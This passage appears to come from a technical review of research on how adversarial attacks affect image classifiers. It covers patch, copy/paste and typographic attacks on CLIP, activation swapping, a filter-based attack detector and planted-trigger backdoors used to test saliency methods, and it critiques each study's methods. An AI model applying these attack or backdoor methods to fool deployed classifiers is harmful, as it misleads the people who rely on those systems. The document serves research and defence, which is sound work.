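3. Run the attack with its perturbation multiplied by the mask:

$$\hat\delta=\arg\min_\delta\ \|\delta\odot M^{(S)}\|_p+\lambda\, f\big(x+\delta\odot M^{(S)}\big).$$

4. Record $\mathrm{cost}(S)$, the norm of $\hat\delta\odot M^{(S)}$.
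5. Open one more region $r$, attack again, and record the change in cost.
6. Average that change over the possible sets $S$.

The function $f$ measures how far the network is from outputting the target class, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much this counts against the size of the perturbation. With $\Lambda$ for the set of all $n=64$ regions, the average in the last step is

$$\phi_r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq\Lambda\setminus\{r\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[\mathrm{cost}(S\cup\{r\})-\mathrm{cost}(S)\big].$$

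The weights give every set size the same total influence, which is equivalent to averaging over every possible order of opening the regions. The values add up to $\mathrm{cost}(\Lambda)-\mathrm{cost}(\emptyset)$.

The last term causes a problem because an attack that isn't allowed to change any pixels can't succeed. Wang and colleagues therefore enlarge the image by a sixth in each dimension and define $\mathrm{cost}(\emptyset)$ as the cost of an attack on the added border alone. For the costs to be comparable, the attack must also be able to change the border in all the other runs. The values therefore measure how much a region helps an attacker who can already change the border, whose area is 36% of the original image's, or about 23 grid regions.

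In a constructed example with two regions, A and B, the attack cost is 10 if the attack can change neither region, 4 if it can change only A, 8 if only B, and 3 if both.

| Order of opening | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 − 10 = −6 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| B, then A | 3 − 8 = −5 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| Shapley value (average) | −5.5 | −1.5 |

The values sum to −7, the total change in attack cost from 10 to 3. They are negative because opening a region lowers the cost, so the most useful region has the most negative value. Wang and colleagues apparently reverse the sign in their figures, since they show the helpful regions in red and describe regions with negative values as raising the cost.

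Opening either region reduces the perturbation size needed for a successful attack by less when the other is already open, so the two are partly interchangeable. Protecting A in the fully open image raises the size needed from 3 to 8, while protecting B raises it only to 4. If perturbations were limited to size 5, protecting A would therefore stop the attack, but protecting B would not.

### Similar regions, different perturbations

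Wang and colleagues tested three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18) on four datasets: Pascal VOC (everyday objects), CUB200-2011 (bird species), Stanford Dogs (dog breeds) and CelebA (facial attributes such as smiling). They used the Carlini–Wagner attack to minimise the L2 norm of the perturbation and the basic iterative method for the L-infinity norm.

The L2 and L-infinity attacks produced perturbations that looked different, but their attributions were more alike. In one photograph of a girl, the L-infinity perturbation covered the whole image evenly, but the high attributions were mostly on her face. To compare two maps, the researchers rescaled each to run from 0 to 1, then divided the sum of the smaller values at each position by the sum of the larger ones, so identical maps score 1. The attributions averaged 0.72 over the 12 combinations of dataset and network,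 and the perturbation magnitudes averaged 0.54. The attributions scored higher in every combination.

These scores come from only ten images per combination. They are also hard to interpret without a baseline, because two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.5. Rescaling also magnifies tiny differences in a nearly uniform L-infinity perturbation.

A nearly linear classifier would produce this pattern. For example, its margin on an image might be 0.6, with changes to pixel A lowering the margin at a rate of 3 and changes to pixel B lowering it at a rate of 1.

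| | L-infinity attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cost with A only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cost with B only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cost with both | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Changes to A and B when both are open | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.18 and 0.06 |

The attack's difficulty is almost the same under both norms, although the L-infinity attack changes the pixels equally and the L2 attack changes A three times as much. The L-infinity norm measures only the largest change, so changing the less useful pixel by the same amount doesn't increase it. The size of an L-infinity perturbation in a region is therefore a poor guide to the region's importance. We also learn little about these particular networks from the agreement between the two sets of attributions. If the networks were exactly linear, the attack's difficulty could be computed from a gradient map alone.

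### Errors in the costs

Letting an attack change an additional region cannot increase the size of the smallest perturbation that succeeds, because the attack can leave that region unchanged. Wang and colleagues nonetheless found regions that increased the measured size when added. These increases must come from attacks that failed to find the smallest perturbation.

An attack that narrowly misses the smallest perturbation can distort the Shapley values. If the attack in the two-region example had found a perturbation of 5 instead of 3 when both regions were open, B's value would change from −1.5 to −0.5 and A's from −5.5 to −4.5. Opening B after A would even seem to increase the required perturbation by 1. Each Shapley value is computed from differences between upper bounds, and the errors in those bounds need not cancel.

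The exact formula would also require an attack for each of the $2^{64}$ sets of regions (about 18 billion billion), so Wang and colleagues used a sample of the sets. In the example, sampling only the order "A, then B" would give −6 and −1 rather than −5.5 and −1.5.

The analyst must also choose the grid and the border. Wang and colleagues describe the results as insensitive to both, and their example images of birds show similar important regions for different grids. But they acknowledge that changing the border size changed the perturbations and the attributions. A stricter check would be to protect the highest-ranked regions, run a stronger attack, and compare the increase in the perturbation size needed with the increase from protecting random regions of the same area and shape.

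### Interactions between perturbation pixels

Regional costs don't show how the parts of one finished perturbation work together. For that, Wang and colleagues keep the perturbation $\delta$ fixed and switch off parts of it, which restores those pixels to their clean values. The reward of a set $S$ of perturbation pixels is the target class's logit minus the correct class's:

$$z(S)=z_t\big(x+\delta\odot M^{(S)}\big)-z_y\big(x+\delta\odot M^{(S)}\big).$$

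Each pixel $i$ gets a Shapley value $\phi_i$ for this reward. The researchers then treat a group of pixels as a single player, which is either entirely on or entirely off, and compute its value $\phi'_S$. The interaction is the difference

$$I[S]=\phi'_S-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i .$$

They interpret a positive $I$ as cooperation and a negative one as conflict.

The formula doesn't support this interpretation. For example, a perturbation might have three pixels, $a$, $b$ and $c$, where changing $a$ and $b$ together raises the reward by 4, changing only one of them does nothing, and $c$ is irrelevant. The Shapley values of $a$ and $b$ are then 2 each, and the pair treated as a single player gets 4, so the interaction is zero even though neither pixel works without the other. If instead all three pixels were needed for a gain of 6, each would get 2 and the merged pair would get 3. The interaction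 of $a$ and $b$ would be −1, which would be read as a conflict even though the pixels only have an effect together. Computing each pixel's value with the rest of its group switched off would give the expected answer of 4 in the first case.

Wang and colleagues use the strength of the interaction, ignoring its sign, to build what they call perturbation components. They start from blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and repeatedly merge groups of four neighbours whose interaction exceeds a threshold. To keep the computation manageable, they divide each pixel's change into small equal slices, estimate the effect of a slice from the gradient, and average over sampled sets. The components often didn't match anything a person would name. In one photograph, one component covered a girl's neck, hair and other areas.

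They then compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. A component counted as foreground if more of its pixels lay on the object than off it. For each component, they also switched off its part of the perturbation and checked whether the correct class's logit or the target's changed more. For the bird images, this experiment used only 10 of the 200 species.

| Images and training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
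|---|---|---|---|
| **Components mainly on the foreground** | | | |
| Birds, ordinary | 63.8% | 69.0% | 62.6% |
| Birds, robust | 80.8% | 78.6% | 84.9% |
| Pascal VOC, ordinary | 55.6% | 66.2% | 60.8% |
| Pascal VOC, robust | 90.4% | 85.7% | 89.2% |
| **Components acting mainly on the correct class's logit** | | | |
| Birds, ordinary | 62.8% | 44.0% | 58.2% |
| Birds, robust | 77.9% | 68.4% | 82.8% |
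| Pascal VOC, ordinary | 34.9% | 43.8% | 31.6% |
| Pascal VOC, robust | 55.3% | 63.1% | 48.2% |

The differences were in the same direction in all twelve comparisons. Robust networks had a larger share of components on the object and a larger share that worked mainly by changing the correct class's score. The first result may hold even if the interaction measure is flawed, because it depends mostly on where the components lie.

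Wang and colleagues take it as confirmation that adversarially trained networks focus on the foreground. Moayeri and colleagues found that such networks were among those that lost the most accuracy when the background turned grey. These findings seem to conflict, but the two studies measure different things. A network can rely on the background to recognise clean images and still be easiest to attack through the object.

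### Regions for classification and regions for attack

In *Spatially Correlated Patterns in Adversarial Images*, Chattopadhyay, Yip and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the regions that matter for classification from those that an attack changes. They used class activation maps from VGG-16 to mark the "region of importance", and defined the "region of attack" as the pixels that the fast gradient sign method altered by more than a threshold. Together, these regions divide each image into four parts: important and attacked, important only, attacked only, and neither.

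The two regions overlapped little, with average similarity between 0.19 and 0.30 for individual images of digits, clothing, cats and dogs, on a scale where identical maps score 1. The second region is questionable because that attack method moves every pixel equally unless the pixel's gradient is zero or its value reaches black or white. A map of the most altered pixels may therefore reflect those exceptions more than the places where the attack affected the classifier.

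The researchers then blanked the "attacked only" region, using one shape for each class, and attacked the blanked images. If this region mattered only to the attack, accuracy on clean images should stay the same and accuracy under attack should rise.

| Images | Clean accuracy, before → after blanking | Accuracy under attack, before → after blanking |
|---|---|---|
| Cells infected with malaria | 99.79% → 99.68% | 5.85% → 46.11% |
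| Uninfected cells | 99.21% → 99.56% | 7.55% → 45.06% |
| Cats | 98.97% → 85.35% | 3.47% → 3.49% |
| Dogs | 99.87% → 99.89% | 7.37% → 2.67% |

The prediction held for the blood cells but failed for the cats and dogs. One reason may be that cats and dogs appear in different positions, so a fixed shape can't cover the same part of every animal. The attack was too weak to test the prediction on the digits and clothing, since it left accuracy above 90% even without blanking.

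The gain on blood cells is large, but its cause is uncertain. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not blank a random region of equal size for comparison, and their procedure allowed the second attack to change the blanked pixels. Setting those pixels to black or white may have weakened the attack because values at the limit can move in only one direction. Keeping the region's original pixels and barring the attack from changing them would avoid this problem.

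### Patches with no limit on the change

A patch attack can change the pixels inside one region to any values but cannot change pixels elsewhere. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested such patches on four vision transformers that they had fine-tuned to classify whether an image shows a person. They optimised each patch to lower the predicted probability of "person" while varying its position, size, angle and lighting, and added creases like those in clothing.

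| Network and its original training | People missed with the patch |
|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet-21k (the larger collection) | 40.04% |
| DINOv3 | 65.17% |
| ViT, ImageNet-1k | 66.40% |
| DINO, trained without labels | 99.97% |

Cools and colleagues suggest that training on more varied data improves resistance. The two ViT networks fit that idea, but they provide only one comparison.

It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from the patch's pattern. In testing, the patches took up 30% to 60% of the image, so some of them probably hid much of the person. Testing a grey square or random noise of the same size would show how many people the networks miss because of the covering alone, but the study leaves that comparison to future work. The success rate also counts people whom the network would have missed anyway. DINOv3 missed 31% of people in its ordinary test, which is hard to reconcile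 with the clean accuracy of 94.2% that the study reports elsewhere.

### Pasting in natural objects

Looking at a patch that works may not reveal why it works. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) adjusted the internal activations of an image generator, instead of individual pixels, to make patches that people can describe. One patch that made ResNet-50 classify bees as flies contained coloured balls. The balls might have caused the error, but so might some other pattern in the patch that nobody noticed.

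A copy/paste attack tests whether a generated patch changes the network's prediction through its visible feature or through a hidden pattern. It pastes a photograph of a natural object with the same visible feature into the original image. For a patch with coloured circles, the object was a traffic light, which is unlikely to share a hidden pattern with the patch. The network gave one photograph a 55% probability of "bee" before the traffic light was added and a 97% probability of "fly" afterwards.

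A successful prediction in the copy/paste test is stronger evidence than a saliency map. A map describes an output the researcher already has, and people can usually find a plausible explanation for whatever it highlights. In the copy/paste test, the researcher has to predict the result on a new image, where a wrong explanation would probably fail.

A successful attack is weaker evidence for an explanation when more attempts were allowed. If a pasted object changed the classifier's label from bee to fly 1% of the time by luck and 50% of the time when the explanation was right, one success in one attempt would favour the explanation by 50 to 1. With ten objects to choose from, at least one would succeed by luck about 10% of the time, and the ratio would fall to about 10 to 1. Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural patches for most of their attacks, and displayed the six source images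 out of 50 on which each worked best. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept.

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) replaces human choice of the pasted image with an automated search. The program generates adversarial patches, then searches 265,457 natural images for those that produce the most similar activations near the network's output. It discards images that the network already associates with the target class, tests the 300 closest matches, and keeps the ten that work best. It found working patches for all nine copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks that the researchers knew of. It also discovered new attacks, such as pasting a cat onto an image of an envelope to make the network classify it as a carton.

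The success rates were modest. For attacks between similar classes, 6.9% of 50,000 selected patches caused the intended error at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from images of the target class after the same amount of screening. An unrelated object can therefore be nearly as misleading as a piece of the target, but this comparison doesn't show how much the search improves on randomly chosen natural images. For attacks between clothing and traffic-related objects, only one patch in 1,000 worked at least half the time.

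These patches cover about 15% of the image, and their pixels can change by any amount. They reveal associations a network has learned, such as one between coloured circles and flies, but an attack limited to changes of 8/255 per pixel may exploit something else.

Another way to test explanations is to plant the cause of an error in advance. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to make specific mistakes on images containing certain triggers, such as answering "bullfrog" whenever an image contained a smiley emoji. They then ran 16 saliency methods on images containing a trigger and measured how well each saliency map matched the trigger's location. Most did little better, if at all, than a simple edge detector.

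Casper and colleagues also tested nine methods that generate images of possible triggers from the network alone. For each method, 100 people used the generated images to try to pick the true trigger from eight options. Random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and people averaged below 50% even with the best methods. No method worked reliably for triggers that changed the style of the whole image. They add that planted triggers may be easier to find than natural flaws, because networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly.

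## Swapping internal activations between clean and attacked images

Activation swapping, often called activation patching in the literature, can show which parts of a network carry an attack's effect to the output. A researcher runs the network on a clean image and on its attacked version, copies some activations from one run into the other, and lets the network finish. The swap measures how much the attack's changes to those activations affect the output. Neuron sensitivity measures only how far the attack moves each channel, and restricting the attack to certain regions shows only which pixels the attack depends on.

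### Adversarial Intervention

In *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, Coppola and Lee (2024) swap the channels of a convolutional layer, a method they call Adversarial Intervention. They split the network at that layer into $g_A$, which turns the image into channels, and $g_B$, which turns the channels into logits.

1. Run the clean image $x$ and save its channels, $h=g_A(x)$, and its logits, $g_B(h)$.
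2. Attack the image to get $x'$, run it, and save its channels, $h'=g_A(x')$.
3. Choose a set $\Phi$ of $\gamma$ channels. Build $h^\Phi$ by taking the channels in $\Phi$ from $h'$ and all the others from $h$.
4. Run the second part of the network on this mixture to get the logits $g_B(h^\Phi)$.
5. Compare the logits and the predicted class with those of the clean run.
6. Average over many images, then repeat with other sets of channels.

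The average effect on logits is the mean straight-line distance between the two logit vectors, and the average effect on accuracy is the share of images that the swap makes the network misclassify:

$$\mathrm{AEL}_\Phi=\mathbb{E}\big[\|g_B(h)-g_B(h^\Phi)\|_2\big],\qquad \mathrm{AEA}_\Phi=1-P(\hat y^{\Phi}=y).$$

Here $\hat y^\Phi$ is the predicted class after the swap. The second formula starts from 1 because Coppola and Lee use only images that the network classifies correctly to begin with. They score a single channel by averaging over every set of size $\gamma$ that contains it.

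Coppola and Lee tried every set size on their two smaller networks but stopped at sets of four channels on the largest, because the number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of channels. A layer with 16 channels has 560 possible sets of three, and a layer with 32 channels has 35,960 possible sets of four.

A swap can have a large effect on the logits without bringing the label any closer to flipping. Suppose the clean logits are 5 for "cat" and 4 for "dog". If a swap changes them to 8 and 7, the effect is 4.2 in Euclidean distance, but the margin between them is still 1. Changing them to 4.4 and 4.6 flips the label, though the effect is only 0.85. The change in the margin would be a better measure of how much a swap contributes to an error.

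### A few channels can break a network

The main experiments used Auto-PGD, with a budget of 8/255 for colour photographs and 0.30 for digits. These attacks, when applied in full, reduced accuracy to zero on all three networks. Coppola and Lee swapped channels only in the first convolutional layer.

| Images | Network | Channels in the layer | Largest losses of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 7s | Four-layer convolutional network | 16 | Little from one channel; over 70 points from some sets of seven |
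| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 16 | Up to 19 points from one channel; up to 98 from three |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | EfficientNetV2 | 32 | Over 50 points from some sets of four |

On CIFAR-10, swapping most sets of three channels did little damage. The channels that did the most damage in sets of three also did the most damage when swapped alone, and the ranking stayed fairly stable as more channels were swapped. The attack's effect on this network therefore depends heavily on a few channels.

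These channels may rank highly because they strongly influence the output under any disturbance, rather than because they are weak points for attacks in particular. Copying in channels from an image with random noise of the same size as the attack would show how much of the ranking is specific to attacks, but Coppola and Lee do not report this comparison.

They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the size of the perturbation, and with HopSkipJump, which looks for a nearby misclassified image using only the network's outputs. The full attacks reduced accuracy to 0.37% and 1.86% respectively, but swapping channels did comparable damage only when nearly all 16 were included. Still, the effects of different channel sets on the logits were highly correlated across the three attacks.

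Coppola and Lee conclude that the other two attacks spread their effect over more channels. The results could also reflect how far each attack pushes the image past the point where the label changes. Suppose the clean margin is 1 and 16 channels contribute equally to each attack. Auto-PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. If it pushes the margin to −9, each channel lowers the margin by 0.625, and any two are enough to cause an error. If an attack that seeks the smallest perturbation stops at −0.01, each channel lowers the margin by about 0.063, and 15 of them still leave it slightly above zero. Enlarging the smaller perturbations until all three attacks reach the same margin, then repeating the swaps, would separate the two explanations.

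### Does kernel size cause vulnerability?

Each channel comes from a kernel, a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image. Channels whose kernels had larger weights, as measured by the L2 norm, tended to do more damage when swapped. Coppola and Lee suggest that large weights amplify the adversarial noise. But large weights also amplify the ordinary image, so it isn't obvious that they make the noise relatively more important.

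This link is a correlation, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks in the plots. The plots show each channel once for every set size, up to 15 times, so a network with 16 kernels produces as many as 240 points.

An intervention would change the magnitude of a kernel's weights and repeat the attack, but multiplying them all by a constant would not be a useful test. As with neuron sensitivity, a ReLU network can offset the change. If the kernel and its constant term are doubled and the later weights applied to that channel are halved, every swap has the same effect as before. Many networks also rescale each channel after the convolution, which cancels the change automatically. Kernel magnitude can therefore be a cause only in combination with the weights that follow.

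A better test would be to train several copies of the network, limit the total amplification along a random selection of channels in each copy, and run a new attack on each one. If amplification causes vulnerability, swapping activations in the limited channels should do less damage. The copies should also resist the full attack better, unless the vulnerability moves to other channels.

### The two directions of swapping

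Activations, like image regions, can be swapped in two directions. Copying attacked activations into the clean run tests whether they are enough to cause an error, and copying clean ones into the attacked run tests whether they repair it. Here too, the results can disagree. The example below uses two networks. In each, an attack raises the values of channels A and B, written $a$ and $b$, from 0 to 1.

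| Run | Margin is $1-1.5a-1.5b$ | Margin is $1-2ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 1 | 1 |
| Attacked image | −2 | −1 |
| Attacked A copied into the clean run | −0.5 (causes the error) | 1 (no effect) |
| Clean A copied into the attacked run | −0.5 (error remains) | 1 (repairs the error) |

In the additive network, A is enough to cause the error, but restoring A's clean value doesn't correct it because B is also enough. A's effect on the margin is 1.5 in both directions, so the two swaps differ only in whether the predicted label changes. In the network where the channels interact, copying A's attacked value into the clean run has no effect on the margin, while restoring its clean value in the attacked run has an effect of 2. A researcher who ran only the first test would find no evidence that A was involved.

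When all of a network's information passes through one layer, swapping activations in either direction produces the same set of runs. For example, restoring three of 16 channels in the attacked run produces exactly the same activations as copying the other 13 attacked channels into the clean run. Coppola and Lee's experiments on every set size therefore include tests of repair, although Coppola and Lee don't present them that way. For the Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump attacks, nearly every channel had to be swapped to cause errors, so restoring a few was enough to repair many answers. For Auto-PGD, some sets of seven attacked channels had negligible effects, so restoring the other nine channels in the attacked run would have undone nearly all the damage.

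### States that no image produces

A swap usually creates a combination of activations that no single image could produce. ResNet-20's first layer turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 16 channels of 32 × 32, or 16,384 activations. The channels all depend on the same pixels, so most combinations of their values could not come from any image. An error after a swap might come from this mismatch rather than from the attack's effect on the copied channels.

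The risk is probably small in the first layer, where a perturbation of 8/255 changes most activations only slightly. It grows in later layers, where activations from the clean and attacked runs may differ greatly. As a control, a researcher could change the same channels by the same amount in random directions. If this rarely changes the label, the size of the mismatch alone does not explain the errors.

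Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that mixing activations from two images can give an answer that is wrong for both. They trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in images where each patch was either fully black or empty. In one test, they ran the network on an image of a single rectangle, but replaced the rectangle's token with the one from an image of the same rectangle and two squares. At two of the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, although the images contained one and three objects.

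Huang and Chang interpret such results as evidence that the tokens contain inaccurate information about the count. But the uncopied tokens still came from the one-object image, so the network may have combined conflicting evidence into an answer in between. A swap that yields a third answer shows that the copied activations affect the output, but not what information they contain.

### Readable information and used information

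Researchers often study what activations contain by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from them. A successful probe shows that the information is readable, but the network might not use it. Huang and Chang tested whether their counting network did by comparing probes with swaps at every layer.

A vision transformer has a class token as well as tokens for the image patches. Its layers gradually add information from the patches to the class token, and the network computes its answer from that token alone. Huang and Chang trained probes to read the total count from single tokens, then swapped tokens between pairs of images with different counts.

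| Layers | Count readable from an object's token | Count readable from the class token | Swaps that change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Poorly | Poorly | The token at a position where only one image has an object |
| Middle | Only partly | Over 90% accuracy | The token of an object that appears in both images |
| Final | Over 90% accuracy | Over 90% accuracy | The class token |

The result in the middle layers is surprising because the swapped object is present in both images. Copying its token from an image of two objects into an image of one changed the answer from 1 to 2, so the token must have carried some information about the rest of its image. Yet the probes could barely decode the count from that token. They decoded it easily from the class token, but swapping the class token at the same layers did not change the answer. The pattern held over 20 pairs of images.

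Part of this mismatch follows from the network's design, because the patches can't affect the answer after the last exchange of information between tokens, even if a probe can decode information from them. The swap also doesn't show that the network doesn't use the count in the class token at the middle layers. Later layers keep adding information from the patches, which still come from the original image, and this may overwrite the swapped value. Swapping the class token and all the object tokens together would test that. A low probe score is also weak evidence that information is absent, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

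The same caution applies to attacked images. A probe might detect signs of the wrong class in hundreds of activations, but only a swap can show which of them contribute to the error.

### Removing filters to detect attacks

*CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) recognises attacked images by intervening on channels, each of which is produced by a kernel called a filter. The method removes the filters of the last convolutional layer one at a time and records how much each removal lowers the probability of the predicted class. Debbi calls this drop the filter's counterfactual information, and calls a filter causal if the drop is positive. Each class also has a prototype, the image that the network assigns to the class with the highest confidence.

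Four rules use these values to flag an image as attacked:

- The image has no causal filters, or almost none.
- Its filter values correlate poorly with those of the prototype for the predicted class.
- It has too few filters whose removal makes no difference.
- Its most important filters are not among the prototype's most important ones.

The first rule detected every image attacked with the basic iterative method on ImageNet, because none of these images had a causal filter. Their predictions probably still depended on some filters, but the attack seems to have made the network so confident that removing any one filter hardly changed the probability. With two classes, a filter whose removal lowers the margin from 20 to 15 changes the probability by only 0.0000003. PGD images also lost nearly all their causal filters when Debbi doubled the budget from 8 to 16, which fits this explanation.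 Simply flagging extremely confident predictions might work just as well.

Debbi tested the correlation rule on 6,000 ImageNet photographs, flagging an image if its predicted class was not among the five best-matching prototypes. The table gives the share of images flagged, calculated from the numbers that passed. The Square attack makes random changes and uses only the network's outputs. In cells with two figures, the first is for attacks aimed at a particular wrong class and the second is for attacks aimed at any wrong class.

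| Images | Attacks that succeeded | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 29.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 91.4%, 93.6% | 91.4%, 81.7% |
| PGD | 92.6%, 89.5% | 85.8%, 82.8% |
| Basic iterative method | 93.2%, 96.4% | 100%, 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 33.3%, 36.2% | 66.1%, 68.3% |
| Square | 57.5% | 66.0% |

Debbi's summary gives 33.9% and 31.7% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, but these are the shares that passed the test, not the shares flagged. The 42.4% it gives for Square matches neither the share that passed nor the share flagged.

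The rule raises too many false alarms to be practical. If one image in 100 were attacked with PGD, about 97% of the alarms would be for clean images. The rule that compares the most important filters is worse, since it flags 72% to 77% of clean photographs.

False alarms on CIFAR-10 were lower, at 10% for the correlation rule, but the attacks there were very weak. Even with a budget of 24/255, PGD aimed at any wrong class changed only 1,049 of 10,000 labels, so most of the "adversarial" images in this test had not fooled the network. Debbi attributes the low success rate to the resilience of CIFAR-10, but the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench loses all its accuracy at a third of that budget, so the attacks were probably set up badly.

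Debbi reports no test against an attacker who knows the method. The attacker could stop before the network became unusually confident and adjust the perturbation to keep the filter values close to the target class's prototype. Removing filters one at a time can also miss filters that can substitute for each other, just as masking regions one at a time can miss interchangeable regions.

### Attention heads that read text

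CLIP is a model trained to match photographs with captions, which lets it classify an image by comparing it with the written names of the classes. This training also teaches it to recognise words inside photographs. A typographic attack adds a misleading word to an image, such as "goose" on a picture of a cat. The word is plainly visible, so the attack is not limited to small perturbations, but the correct label stays the same.

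Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the parts of CLIP that carry the word to the output. They studied attention heads, the units in each layer that gather information from the patches and add it to the class token. Their search combined an observed score with an intervention:

1. Add text at a known position to 10,000 photographs and measure what share of each head's attention to the patches falls on the text.
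2. Rank the heads by this share.
3. Take the next head in the ranking, set its contribution to the class token to zero, and measure accuracy on images with and without added text.
4. Keep the head switched off if this improves accuracy on the images with text. Otherwise, switch it back on.
5. Stop when accuracy on ordinary images would fall by a percentage point or when ten heads in a row have failed to help.

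The table shows the results on 100 ImageNet classes for five sizes of CLIP, from smallest to largest. The last column gives results for a simple alternative, in which a program finds the added text and blurs it.

| Model | Heads switched off | Accuracy without text | With text | With text, heads off | With text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
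| H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Switching off at most a tenth of the heads recovered 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to the added text. Some improvement was guaranteed, because the search chose heads that helped on images of this kind when switched off. Accuracy also rose by 9 to 31 points on three collections of photographs with real or handmade text, which is better evidence. In a model that diagnoses skin lesions, adding text reduced accuracy on one dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the chosen heads raised it to 81.4%.

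Blurring the text worked better on all five models, most clearly on G. The selected heads therefore account for only part of the attack's effect, and the rest must come from other heads or layers.

Hufe and colleagues also varied the heads' influence gradually. A head's attention adds up to 1 across all tokens, so they set the class token's share to $\alpha$ and scaled the patches' shares to add up to $1-\alpha$. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the attack became steadily weaker. This graded response is stronger evidence than a single removal, which could have helped by accident. The heads also seem to be involved in ordinary reading, since switching them off reduced accuracy at recognising printed words by 9 to 31 points.

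Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that researchers normally test a defence against attacks designed to defeat it. They consider this infeasible for typographic attacks, which give no gradient to follow. But such a test doesn't require a gradient, because an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever fools the altered model.

### Comparing scores with measured effects

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, argue that a head that attends to text might not pass the word on, so the ranking in *Dyslexify* may reflect correlation instead of causation. The criticism applies to the ranking but not to the final selection, because Hufe and colleagues test every head by switching it off.

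Liu and colleagues train a sparse dictionary, a network that represents each head's output as a combination of a few features from a large set, and score the heads in two ways. The clarity score measures the similarity among the images that most activate a feature. Features that respond to text score low because their images often have nothing in common except writing. The text attribution score uses gradients to measure how much a feature depends on attention to patches with text.

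To check these scores, they suppressed heads one at a time and measured how much accuracy each suppression recovered on images with text. They then compared the ranking of heads by score with the ranking by measured effect, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement.

| Score | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Text attribution | 0.57 | 0.35 |
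| Gradients without a sparse dictionary | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The scores are a useful guide but a rough one, especially for the larger model. The dictionary adds little to the ranking, since plain gradients did about as well or better in three of four comparisons. The larger model's figures may be lower partly because the check suppresses one head at a time, which underestimates the importance of heads that can replace one another.

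A further control casts doubt on whether all the selected heads read text. Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes and got almost the same ranking by text attribution, so the heads seem to respond to anything that looks like writing, even if it is illegible. On the smaller model, even a blank or solid border gave a ranking that predicted the measured effects nearly as well as text did, at about 0.55, so some of that model's supposed text heads may simply respond to borders.

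The intervention still worked well. Liu and colleagues stopped the selected heads from passing any patch information to the class token. On photographs of objects with misleading sticky notes, average accuracy over five CLIP models rose from 45.6% to 82.4% with heads chosen by clarity, compared with 63.7% for *Dyslexify*. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1 point on average, though the largest model lost about 3. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong reduced the average loss to 0.2 points, but it also lowered accuracy on the sticky-note photographs to 76.8%.

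Researchers can also intervene on single features instead of whole heads. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that only 10% to 15% of the features in CLIP's deeper layers are steerable, meaning that adjusting them can control the model's output. A feature that people can recognise may therefore give them little control, just as a model may not use information that can be read from its activations. The paper claims the best defence against typographic attacks at the time, but Liu and colleagues describe its results as comparable to those of an earlier method that adds a trained prefix to the class names.

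Suppressing a head or feature removes its response to the added text, but also everything else it does. Activation swapping could avoid this when the same photograph exists with and without the added word, as in the ImageNet tests by Hufe and colleagues. Copying a head's output from the run without the word into the run with it would restore the head's normal contribution, so any improvement in the classification would come from undoing the word's effect on that head.

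## Counterfactual images and how they differ from adversarial examples

A counterfactual image is an altered version of a photograph that the classifier labels differently. It shows a change to the photograph that would change the prediction, whereas suppressing an attention head can show only that the head affected the prediction. If a classifier labels a photograph of a black bird "crow" but labels it "blackbird" once someone colours the beak yellow, the beak's colour must affect the label. Counterfactual images can add or reshape content as well as delete it, unlike the smallest label-changing removals described in an earlier section. However, adversarial examples also fit this definition, because they are slightly altered images that the classifier labels differently.

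### The counterfactual objective

The idea of a counterfactual comes from philosophy. David Lewis held that "if S had been the case, Q would have been the case" is true when Q holds in the possible world most similar to ours in which S holds. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) turned this idea into a calculation for automated decisions. In its standard example, a bank's program refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if they earned £45,000.

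For an input $x$, a model with output $f$ and a desired output $y'$, they look for the nearest input that gives that output:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x').$$

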